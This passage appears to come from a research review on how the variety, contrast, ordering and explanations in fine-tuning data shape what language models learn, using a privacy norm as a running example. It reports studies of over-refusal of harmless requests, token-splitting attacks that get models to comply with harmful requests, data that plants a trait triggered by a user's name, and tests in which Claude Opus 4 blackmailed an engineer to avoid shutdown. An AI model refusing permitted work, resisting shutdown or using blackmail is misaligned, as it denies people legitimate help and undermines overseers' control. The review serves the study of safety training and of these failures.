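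They then tested whether dividing the same prompts in new ways could substitute for adding new prompts. They cut the number of distinct prompts for Llama 3.2 3B to a half, a quarter and an eighth of the full set. In some runs, they replaced the missing prompts with extra divisions of the remaining ones. The table shows how often the model complied with new harmful requests divided in ways chosen to get past its refusals, and how much accuracy it lost on school mathematics.

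| Training prompts | Harmful requests it complied with | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 39% | |
| Full set | 2% | −7.5 points |
| One-eighth, no extra divisions | 6% | −15.9 points |
| One-eighth, with extra divisions | 21% | −25.9 points |

The extra surface forms did not make up for the missing prompts, and with one-eighth of the prompts they made the results worse. But the result depended on the training method. The models in the table learned to reproduce the original model's output. When Wolf and colleagues instead trained a model to reproduce the original's internal activity, it complied with 1% to 3% of the harmful requests, regardless of how many prompts it had seen.

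The experiments used one model and one run per condition, so small differences may be noise. Paraphrasing also changes more than dividing a word differently does, so it could still add useful variety. For a developer who trains on outputs, as standard fine-tuning does, it is safer to assume that a thousand versions of one case teach less than a thousand different cases.

In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of variety in realistic chat data. They started with 117,000 instructions, all answered by one model, and selected sets of 10,000 that ranged from the least to the most varied. They measured variety by topic, by descriptive tags (such as a request's intent or subject) and by tokens, separately for instructions and responses. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each set and had another model score its answers. A score of 50 meant the answers were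 as good as those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples.

| What varied | Effect when instructions varied | Effect when responses varied |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | +5.4 |

Each figure is the fitted change in score from the least varied set to the most varied. The rows are only roughly comparable, because "most varied" means something different for topics than for tokens. Still, varied vocabulary helped in the responses and hurt in the instructions, which shows that developers can't assume more variety is always better. The researchers suspect that a model needs to see the same instruction wording repeatedly to learn how to respond to it, but they did not test this directly.

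The scores measure the general quality of chat answers, so an assistant could score well even if its demonstrations had taught it to refuse every question about medicine.

### Does supervised fine-tuning memorize?

Some researchers blame the training method. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating a city, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

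In the text versions, reinforcement learning raised success at the card game under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning. Every prompt included the new rule, so the models trained with supervised fine-tuning were failing to follow an explicit instruction.

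Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, offer a simpler explanation. Every training prompt stated the same rule, so a model could ignore that part of the prompt without doing worse in training. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts gave the moves other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4, and the fine-tuned models scored zero.

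Lin and colleagues then kept the numbers in the prompt but scored the answers as if the old words were still correct. Under this scoring, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but was answering with the words it had learned in training.

To fix this, they replaced the four move names with random words in every training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. The table gives Qwen's success rates. In the rows with reasoning, the demonstrations include the reasoning before the answer.

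| Training | Sokoban, renamed moves | Cards, faces all count as 5 or all as 7 | Cards, faces count as 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, answers only | 0% | 23–25% | 6% |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 84–92% | 70–71% | 7% |
| Fixed prompt, with reasoning | 22–80% | 90% | 86% |
| Varied prompts, with reasoning | 97–100% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55–76% | 80–87% | 80% |

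For the renamed moves, varying the prompts accounted for nearly all of the improvement, because the model had to read the names when they changed from one example to the next. But in the card game, varied prompts alone barely improved performance on the rule Chu and colleagues had used. The varied training covered several values for the face cards, none above 10, so a king worth 13 required arithmetic with a number the model had not practiced. Only training on demonstrations with reasoning solved that problem.

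Varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles either. On a larger Sokoban grid, Qwen's success fell from 64% to 53%. The model had learned to read the part of the prompt that varied but gained no skill at the rest of the task. For norms, this suggests that varying the recipient would teach an assistant to attend to the recipient, but not to the purpose if it was the same in every demonstration.

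The reply to Chu and colleagues is convincing about the fixed prompts but does not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. Lin and colleagues took their demonstrations with reasoning from a model they had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and kept only its correct solutions. So reinforcement learning helped produce the data, even though the final model learned only from demonstrations.

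Training time also affects what fine-tuning teaches. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, performance outside mathematics improved only slightly or fell, much as in earlier studies. Over eight passes, performance in several other areas dipped, recovered and then exceeded the starting level. Qwen3-14B's score on graduate-level science questions ended at 63%, up from 44%.

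Ren and colleagues also compared repetition with fresh examples. With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave a science score of 60%, against 47% for a single pass through 20,000. Evidently, a model can see each demonstration too few times, as well as see too few demonstrations. Stronger models gained more from the same data, while weaker ones tended to copy the length of the solutions but not their methods.

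The content of the demonstrations mattered less than one might expect. Worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the same model's science score to 53%, while varied mathematics problems without the long reasoning raised it to 48%. Ren and colleagues think the transfer comes from procedures, such as checking a step and going back when it fails.

The same training made the models less safe. They began to justify complying with harmful requests, reasoning for example that an answer was "for educational purposes". Safety declined much more when the demonstrations included long reasoning than when they didn't. The training data were about mathematics, so a developer who judged the demonstrations by their subject would have had no reason to expect them to change how the model treats harmful requests.

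Neither side of the dispute tested norms. In Sokoban, a program can check whether the boxes have reached their targets, which makes reinforcement learning straightforward. Scoring whether an assistant should have disclosed a salary is harder, and a scorer that relies on a surface rule will reward the model for learning that rule.

### Separating requests that look alike

Varied demonstrations make irrelevant features less useful as cues. Contrast examples also show which feature matters, because they look like other examples but call for the opposite response. To reduce false refusals, the obvious approach is to add harmless requests that sound harmful, paired with helpful answers.

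Lu and colleagues tried this with the 250 harmless XSTest questions and found that it helped little. Their explanation starts from how training on one prompt affects the response to another. If a model learns to refuse prompt x, its probability of refusing a different prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity between them:

change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K compares how the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on its weights. When K is large, an adjustment that makes the model refuse one prompt also makes it refuse the other. Lu and colleagues found that K was large between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded like them, and stayed large throughout ordinary safety training, so refusals of both rose together. In one small model, even the probability of refusing to explain how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

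Contrastive refinement adds a stage before safety training. The model receives 250 harmless requests that sound harmful and 500 harmful ones, and training adjusts its internal activity at a middle layer so that the activity becomes more similar for requests within a group and less similar across the two groups. The adjustment is largest for the pairs that are hardest to separate. Later layers stay fixed. Ordinary safety training follows, and the refusals it teaches should then spread less to harmless requests that sound harmful.

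Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, similarity in this internal activity sets an upper limit on K, apart from a small error. A lower limit does not guarantee a lower K, but they also measured K and found it dropped substantially between the two groups.

The table shows results on OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and were not used in training. The last column shows how often the model responded safely to harmful requests from other tests.

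| Model | Safety training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 72% | 72% |
| | With contrast examples added | 69% | 77% |
| | After contrastive refinement | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34% | 95% |
| | With contrast examples added | 53% | 95% |
| | After contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 59% | 93% |
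| | With contrast examples added | 59% | 91% |
| | After contrastive refinement | 85% | 91% |

Refinement clearly reduced false refusals, with little or no loss of safety. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 56% to 51%. We can conclude little from how very well the models did on XSTest, because those questions were in the training data.

The comparison is not entirely fair to ordinary contrast examples. The 250 added questions made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning data, but they were a third of the prompts in the refinement stage, where sampling gave them the same total weight as the other prompts. A larger share of contrast examples in the fine-tuning data might have worked better.

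The refined models may also have learned to separate harmless from harmful requests partly by style. The harmless requests were short questions that researchers had written for XSTest, and the harmful ones came from a different collection. The gains on OR-Bench make it unlikely that the models relied on style alone, but the matched pairs in XSTest would have been a better choice, because "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" differ in little except the target.

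### When contrast sharpens the wrong boundary

Contrast examples help a model find a boundary, even an unwanted one. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show this in *Homeopathic Learning* with examples that can give a model an unwanted trait. These examples had little effect on their own. When the researchers added ordinary examples of the same task without the trait, the model learned the trait but showed it only on prompts with a particular feature.

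In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on requests to name a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with 19th-century names no longer in use. Afterward, the model answered Michael's general questions in the manner of a 19th-century person only 8% of the time. They then added similar requests from James and Alice, answered with names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72% and stayed low for other users, even though the added examples were harmless and contained nothing old-fashioned.

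Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model that attributes the trait, old-fashioned answers, to features of the examples. In the first set, the task (naming a bird) and the user's name always occur together, so either could explain the trait. Training favors the task because it is more prominent and using it requires a smaller change to the model. The trait therefore rarely appears in answers to general questions, which don't involve naming birds. The new examples show the same task without old-fashioned answers, so the name becomes the better explanation.

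Animal conditioning shows a similar effect. If a light and a tone together predict food, an animal that already associates the light with food learns little about the tone. Presenting the light without food weakens that association and lets the one between the tone and food strengthen.

The added examples worked best when they closely matched the originals. Current names for the same species had the largest effect, names of other species had a smaller effect, and general instructions had no effect. Children likewise learned more from comparing two model buildings when the buildings were otherwise alike. Although the tasks were very different, these results are evidence that children and models respond to the same property of the data. They don't suggest a shared mechanism, because the regression model only weighs features and never aligns two examples by their roles.

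Clarke and colleagues found the effect in several other settings, though it was weaker when the trait was broadly harmful behavior. Most of the experiments used two small language models, and one of them could learn a trait without any contrast if it saw enough examples, so the effect is not a general law of fine-tuning. It still undermines checking training examples one at a time, because the same examples can be nearly harmless in one dataset and more harmful in another.

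The privacy demonstrations could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer takes the refusals from real phone transcripts and later writes permitted disclosures, as neatly typed messages, to correct the false refusals. The demonstrations now contrast a patient asking for their own result with a caller asking for someone else's, as the developer intended. But they also differ in format, so a model could learn to disclose medical information to anyone who types neatly. To rule this out, the developer would need a demonstration where the assistant declines a stranger's typed request and another where it gives a patient their result over the phone.

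## Does it matter whether examples are seen together, and in what order?

If those two demonstrations were added to the data, the model would process each one separately during ordinary fine-tuning. Three-year-olds learned what a "jiggy" was far more often when they compared two examples than when they saw the same two one after the other, which is closer to what happens in fine-tuning.

### How examples meet in fine-tuning and in a prompt

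For each demonstration, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error. It averages the gradients over a small batch of B demonstrations and moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here η is the step size and g₁ is the gradient for the first demonstration. Each gradient depends on one demonstration and the current weights, so no part of the calculation matches the patient in one demonstration with the worker in another. If two demonstrations push the weights in the same direction, their effects add up, which favors whatever the two have in common, whether that is a medical topic or an improper recipient.

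Demonstrations also affect each other through the weights, since training on one changes the gradient of the next. For plain gradient descent on two demonstrations, the order makes a difference of about

η² (H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

where H₁ and H₂ describe how each demonstration's gradient changes as the weights change. Because η is small, swapping two demonstrations hardly matters, but the differences can build up over thousands of steps, especially if all the demonstrations of one kind come first. Order can therefore matter in fine-tuning even if the model never aligns anything.

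In-context learning is different because the attention mechanism lets the model use information from earlier examples in a prompt while it processes later ones. This makes comparison possible, but doesn't guarantee that the model matches examples by their roles.

### Does in-context learning generalize better?

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in its prompt with giving it through fine-tuning. One set of facts was made up of comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model then had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp, which requires reversing the comparison. The words were invented so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew.

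The largest difference came from an older set of facts about fictional celebrities. The training data gave a name and then a description, such as the director of a certain film, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With all the facts in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, although guessing among the four options would give 25%. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had practiced producing in other training examples, much as the Sokoban models kept using the move names they had practiced. The near-zero score is therefore partly due to this habit, as well as to a failure to reverse the relation.

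In-context learning also did better on the invented comparisons, by a smaller margin, and on simple deductions such as "all troff are glon, all glon are yomp, so all troff are yomp". In a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone got some reversals right, probably because other facts in the data supported the same conclusions. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the data.

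Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse single sentences. They also gave it the whole training set and asked it to infer what followed from each document. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences worked about as well as in-context learning, and often better. The added text was meant to contain only what followed from the original data, but the model had generated it with the relevant facts together in one prompt.

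This remedy is promising for norms, but the prompt for single sentences included worked examples of reversals, which showed the model which kind of inference to draw. A developer can't write such examples without knowing which relation the model is missing. The experiments also used only two models, both from one family, and on some tests the smaller one did worse in context than after ordinary fine-tuning.

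Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found instead that models usually learned better from fine-tuning than from examples in the prompt. They taught 18 open models artificial languages, in which a grammar determines which strings of symbols are allowed. Their score measures how reliably a model gives an allowed string a higher probability than a string with one error, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods had the same number of strings, though a few models did nearly as well with the strings in the prompt.

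Ghosh and colleagues tested the two methods out of distribution by changing one to five rules of the grammar. They performed equally well, and both worked only on the language with one changed rule.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute some earlier results favoring in-context learning to weak fine-tuning, such as a single pass through the data. Their disagreement with Lampinen and colleagues may have more to do with the tests. Lampinen and colleagues tested reversals and deductions that follow from the facts the model received. Ghosh and colleagues tested languages with a changed grammar rule, and a model can't tell from the training strings which rule will change. A learner that had mastered the original grammar would have no reason to accept strings that break it. Equal scores on the changed languages therefore don't show that fine-tuning and in-context learning are equally good at drawing conclusions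 from examples.

Another difference is that Ghosh and colleagues used models without instruction training, while Lampinen and colleagues used an instruction-trained one for in-context learning. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated their comparison on ordinary English sentences, fine-tuning did better out of distribution. Neither method is better in general, and learning a norm falls somewhere between the tasks they tested. A set of medical refusals doesn't logically determine how to answer the landlord's request, but the relation those refusals share does point to an answer.

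In-context learning and fine-tuning can also reach equal scores while generalizing differently. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had Llama 3 8B sort pairs of numbers below 100 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud", separated by a straight line on a grid. Both methods used the same examples in the same order and reached similar accuracy. But in context, the model tended to classify pairs by which number was larger, and to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with an example. These tendencies were strongest with few examples, and the tendency to compare the numbers was weaker after fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that the string probabilities produced by the two methods became less similar as the models learned the language better.

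Confavreux and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, activity in the middle layers fell into two groups, one for each label. When the model learned from examples in context, this activity still reflected differences between individual inputs. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the loss of detail after fine-tuning may explain why it sometimes generalizes poorly. They observed the two together but did not test whether one caused the other.

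Putting examples together in a prompt also carries a risk, because the model can continue the pattern of labels instead of using the numbers. This happened when the examples strictly alternated between Baz and Rud. The model answered Baz to every new question, even for pairs that the same prompt labeled Rud. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

### Grouping examples and mixing them

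Research on order often compares blocked examples, which come in groups of related cases, with interleaved ones, which come mixed. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned where colored animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. The color determined one coordinate and the animal the other. People saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to place the other 16. In the blocked condition, they saw all the animals of one color together and all the colors of one animal together, and 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 when the same kinds of examples were interleaved.

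Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on this task from scratch and found the opposite. The networks learned the nine examples better when they were mixed, because training on a second block overwrote what the networks had learned from the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The networks failed on new combinations either way. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) reports a similar contrast in another task, where people did much better after blocked training and a standard recurrent network did better after interleaved training.

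In-context learning was closer to the human pattern. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 placed new combinations more accurately when the examples in their prompts were blocked. Russin and colleagues did not fine-tune either model on the task, so their evidence on learning through weights comes from the small networks. Still, their results suggest that the best order for a prompt may not be the best order for fine-tuning.

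The two kinds of learning also compete. If a model can already predict a response from other examples in its prompt, its error is small, so training changes its weights little. When Russin and colleagues interfered with their networks' attention to the examples in the prompt, the networks generalized less well but remembered the examples better once the prompt was gone. Lampinen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their data, where fine-tuning on documents that stated the same fact in several ways worked better if each sentence was a separate training example.

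*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) is the most direct comparison of people and transformers. Participants saw a ring of pictures and digits, with a copy of one of the pictures in the middle, and had to give the digit that went with the middle picture. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that picture's place in the ring. Participants could learn this rule or memorize a digit for each picture.

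| Test | All pictures equally common in training | A few pictures dominated training |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures, which require the rule | 86% | 17% |
| Familiar pictures with no help from the ring, which require memory | 7% | 97% |

These scores are from humans, and guessing would give about 10%. Small transformers responded to variety in much the same way.

People and transformers responded differently to the order of examples. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave two groups of 50 people the same mixture of varied and repetitive trials. People who started with varied trials learned the rule better than those who started with repetitive ones, and remembered the familiar pictures equally well. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first.

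A difference between the tasks may explain why the human result seems to conflict with progressive alignment, in which similar examples come first. People could get the repetitive trials right from memory, whereas Kotovsky and Gentner's four-year-olds had to match a pattern even in the easy trials. Similar examples may prepare a learner for different ones only if the learner needs the relation to get the similar ones right. A run of medical refusals doesn't meet this condition, because the rule "do not discuss medical information" is enough to get them all right.

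### When order changes what a refusal spreads to

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found that the order of pretraining data can affect later fine-tuning. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with four examples in the prompt showing which task applied. The balanced schedule used both tasks equally throughout, while the imbalanced schedule began with one task making up 90% of the training and gradually reduced its share to 50%.

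All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced schedule learned to handle new strings, compared with 22 of 100 on the balanced one. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks. Networks trained on the balanced schedule often started refusing the other task too, especially early in fine-tuning, while those trained on the imbalanced schedule rarely did.

The difference seems to come from how the networks organized the tasks. In the balanced networks, disabling the second layer's attention block reduced accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In the imbalanced networks, it reduced accuracy to 2% on copying the first symbol but left it at 99% on copying the last. When the two tasks relied on separate parts of the network, training the network to refuse one had less effect on the other. But the imbalanced networks also saw more of one task overall,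 so the schedules differed in more than order.

A second experiment changed the order of examples while keeping the total mixture about the same. The networks learned to write short profiles of people, governed by rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". During pretraining, the share of profiles that broke the rules rose from 5% to 80% for one group of networks and stayed at 40% for the other. All the networks were then fine-tuned on profiles that followed the rules. Afterwards, both groups rarely broke the rules when writing freely. But when a prompt called for a specific rule, such as by asking for Bob's job, the networks that had seen mostly rule-following profiles first were less likely to break it.

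These results are a reason to study order in larger models, but they don't tell a developer how to arrange demonstrations. The networks were very small, and only the order of pretraining changed. The schedules also mixed different tasks, or good and bad examples, instead of close and distant examples of the same relation.

### Training data built from structure-mapping theory

Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training*, drew on Gentner's theory directly. They paired each training example with an abstract version of itself. If an example said that Sarah is the mother of John and of Jane, the abstract version kept the relations but hid the names. The model trained on both at once:

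total error = α × error on the abstract version + (1 − α) × error on the original

In the main experiments, α was 0.5, so both versions counted equally. Each batch of examples arrived only once, and the model made four more passes over the original version before moving on to the next batch.

The first test left out one relation from each set, such as the fact that John and Jane are siblings, and checked whether the model had learned it anyway. The second used stories that illustrated proverbs, with the proverb's meaning as the shared structure. The model had to prefer an ending that fit the proverb over a plausible one that did not. The table shows accuracy on the relations and stories not in the training data. For comparison, some models instead trained again on stored examples from earlier in the stream.

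| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With stored examples | With abstract versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, relations | 40.3% | 38.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, relations | 38.3% | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| SmolLM-1.7B, relations | 55.7% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, proverb stories | 60.9% | 59.7% | 61.4% |

The Qwen models gained less than one percentage point. SmolLM gained about ten, but stored examples gave it most of the same benefit. The best evidence that structure matters is a control in which Rahmati and colleagues combined masked sentences that did not belong together. This lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on missing relations to 39.0%, so extra masked text was not enough to help.

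The abstract versions also made order matter less. Across three random orders of the data, the standard deviation of overall accuracy fell from 2.0 percentage points to 0.7, though three orders are too few to measure this well.

The test of missing relations is imperfect because, for 40% of the relational patterns, the researchers had found no rule for deriving the missing relation from the others. More importantly, the researchers removed the names for the model, so it never had to align one family with another. The results therefore give at least modest support for adding abstract structure to training data, but little evidence about comparison.

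None of these experiments tests progressive alignment in fine-tuning. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same demonstrations, one with the close cases first and the other with all the cases shuffled.

### Four ways to teach the privacy norm

A developer could run such a test with the norm "pass information only to those it was meant for", using four training sets with 200 refusals each. All four would also include the same ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

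- **Similar cases only.** People such as callers and employers ask for someone else's medical information.
- **Varied cases only.** The requests also cover grades, travel plans and bank balances. Some come from the wrong person, and others come from a proper recipient with an improper purpose.
- **Similar, then varied.** The first 100 refusals are medical and the other 100 are varied.
- **Aligned pairs.** The 200 varied refusals appear two at a time in the same training text, matched by role. For example, a neighbor asks a clinic about a patient's operation, and another neighbor asks a school about a pupil's grades.

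The test uses the four requests introduced at the start, none of which appears in training. The assistant should answer the patient and the specialist, and refuse the landlord and the marketing team.

| Training set | Prediction from the size principle | Prediction from structure-mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases only | Right about the patient and specialist, wrong about the landlord and marketing team | Right about the patient and specialist, uncertain about the landlord, probably wrong about the marketing team |
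| Varied cases only | Right about all four | Right about the landlord and marketing team, but may refuse the patient and specialist |
| Similar, then varied | Right about all four, whatever the order | Right about all four, more often than if the cases were shuffled |
| Aligned pairs | Right about all four, whether paired or not | Right about all four, more often than if the cases were separate |

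The size principle's predictions assume that the learner already has the right rules in mind and treats the refusals as random samples of what the norm forbids. Suppose one in ten forbidden disclosures is medical. Then 200 medical refusals in a row favor a rule limited to medical information over the general norm by 10²⁰⁰ to 1, enough to overwhelm any ordinary prior. But this learner would not adopt a blanket ban on discussing medical information, because under that ban some of the refusals should have been to patients asking for their own results, and none were. In the other sets, a single refusal about grades eliminates every purely medical rule, wherever it appears in the order.

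Structure-mapping makes less exact predictions. A schema drawn from the similar cases would keep the medical topic, so the landlord's request would fit only part of it. A learner who can't align the varied cases may notice only that they all involve personal information, and so refuse the patient's request too. Putting close cases first, or matched cases together, should make this less likely.

A fine-tuned model might follow neither account. If it learned from the similar cases the way early safety-trained models seem to have learned from their refusals, it would adopt the crude medical rule and get all four requests wrong.

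The most informative comparison is between the varied set and the aligned pairs, because both contain the same cases. The third set contains more medical cases than the varied set, so it needs a shuffled copy of itself as a control.

The aligned pairs also have a weakness, which is that both requests in each pair end in a refusal. The model can therefore predict the second response by copying the first, without using any information about who is asking, and training on the second refusal would then change the weights very little. To prevent this, the developer could sometimes pair a refusal with a similar request that the assistant should answer, and vary which comes first. The other sets would need the same permitted disclosures to keep the comparison fair. As a further control, the developer could put unrelated requests together in the same text, to test whether any benefit comes from matching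 the roles or just from having two requests together.

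## Do explanations of a norm help models as they help children?

None of those four training sets includes a reason for the refusals. A developer could add one to each response. For example, the payroll assistant might tell the landlord that the company keeps the tenant's salary on file to pay the tenant, and that the tenant hasn't agreed to share it. Adults try something similar when they tell children stories with a moral. Young children often miss the moral, but psychologists have found that asking a simple question about the story can help them find it, sometimes more than telling them the moral does.

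### The moral that children miss

Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, gave schoolchildren and adults four stories about moral dilemmas. In one, a girl called Kim gets too much change at a gas station and returns the extra money. Participants then read four shorter stories and chose the one whose message best matched. For Kim's story, one choice repeated the actions (a character pays a restaurant bill and gets change), another the main character, and a third the setting. The right choice kept the theme but changed the character and events, with someone returning candy that belonged to somebody else.

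Across the four stories, third graders chose correctly 11% of the time, fifth graders 45% and adults 91%. Guessing would give 25%, so the third graders, who were eight on average, did worse than chance. They consistently preferred the story with the same actions. The difference between the age groups remained after the researchers took reading comprehension into account.

A child who chooses the wrong story may still know the norm. An eight-year-old may know that Kim should return the money and still think the restaurant story is the closest match. Narvaez and colleagues could not tell whether the younger children had failed to notice the message, forgotten it, or been unable to apply it to new events.

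Walker and Lombrozo (2017), in *Explaining the moral of the story*, describe an earlier study in which five-year-olds watched a television program about a three-legged dog whom others feared at first and later accepted. When researchers asked for the lesson, the children gave answers close to the plot, such as "You should be kind to three-legged dogs." Nothing in a single story rules out that norm. In a separate teaching program, second and third graders still could not find themes they hadn't been taught, even after 14 lessons on finding the themes of stories, with discussion and practice.

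### Asking a child why

Walker and Lombrozo tried a much smaller intervention with five- and six-year-olds. In one of their stories, a short boy named Jocko visits a town of tall people, who laugh at him and later let him join their games. The experimenter stopped twice while reading to ask some children to explain an event ("why was Jocko sad?") and others only to confirm that it happened ("was Jocko sad?"). No one told the children whether their answers were good.

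In the first experiment, with 48 children, those who explained scored 2.7 out of 4 on tasks that tested whether they had found the lesson, and the others scored 1.8. The second experiment had 32 children in each group and added a group who heard the answers from the experimenter, including that it's okay to be friends with people who are different.

| Task | Asked to explain | Told the lesson | Asked only what happened |
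|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the lesson to a real-life problem | 84% | 72% | 63% |
| Stated the lesson in their own words | 41% | 34% | 13% |
| Average score on all five tasks | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Children who had heard the lesson could state it almost as often as those who had explained. But only the children who had explained did better than chance at the hardest task, which was to choose between a new story with the same characters and one with the same lesson. Explaining had not helped with this task in the first experiment. In the second, every child was taught what a "lesson" is at the start of the tasks, which may be why explaining helped.

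In the first row, children who explained scored 12 points higher than children who heard the lesson. That difference is too small to be reliable with groups of this size, though the difference in total scores is reliable. The safest conclusion is that asking children to explain helped, and worked at least as well as telling them the lesson.

Explaining helped the children even though most of them talked about the plot. Only 29% of the explanations in the first experiment and 9% in the second mentioned anything like the lesson, so the benefit did not come from putting it into words. The children who explained also remembered the story no better than the others, so they had not simply paid more attention.

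Walker and Lombrozo suggest that trying to explain an event leads children to look for a simple principle that covers a lot. In *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues found some support for this. Five-year-olds saw evidence that fit two hypotheses, and those who had to explain what they saw were more likely to favor the hypothesis that covered more of it. In another of their studies, explaining made children favor the hypothesis that fit what they already knew.

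Explaining may also lead children to compare. In the jiggy experiment, the researchers used the same question to invite three-year-olds to compare and to explain, so some of the benefit may have come from explaining.

### Demonstrations that include reasons

Fine-tuning a model on reasons differs somewhat from both treatments of the children. The model does more than read a reason, because training makes it more likely to write that reason, but someone else chose the words.

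The best-known evidence that explaining a norm helps models comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They wanted to stop Claude from acting unethically to protect itself or its goal in tests where it works as an agent. In one test, the model reads company email and learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

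Kutasov and colleagues think earlier safety training left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model may have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

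The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the tests. They had used an AI judge to select only transcripts in which the assistant declined the temptation to misbehave. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, which they removed before training. The best version of the instruction told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, work within established rules and leave final decisions to people. In the new responses, the assistant also declined the temptation, but it said more about ethics and values. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

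| Fine-tuning data | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The assistant declines a temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The assistant declines and discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand correct refusals in near-copies of the tests had surprisingly little effect. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data was not the reason.

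The last row is the most striking, because the assistant in those examples faces no temptation. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network before they need human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold and explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide. It also asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

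After this training, the model also reasoned differently in the blackmail test. In the excerpts from Kutasov and colleagues, models that blackmailed called it "an ethical gray area" and put their assigned goal first. The model trained on advice considered five options. It rejected using the affair as leverage, partly because that would violate someone's privacy for its own gain, and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it.

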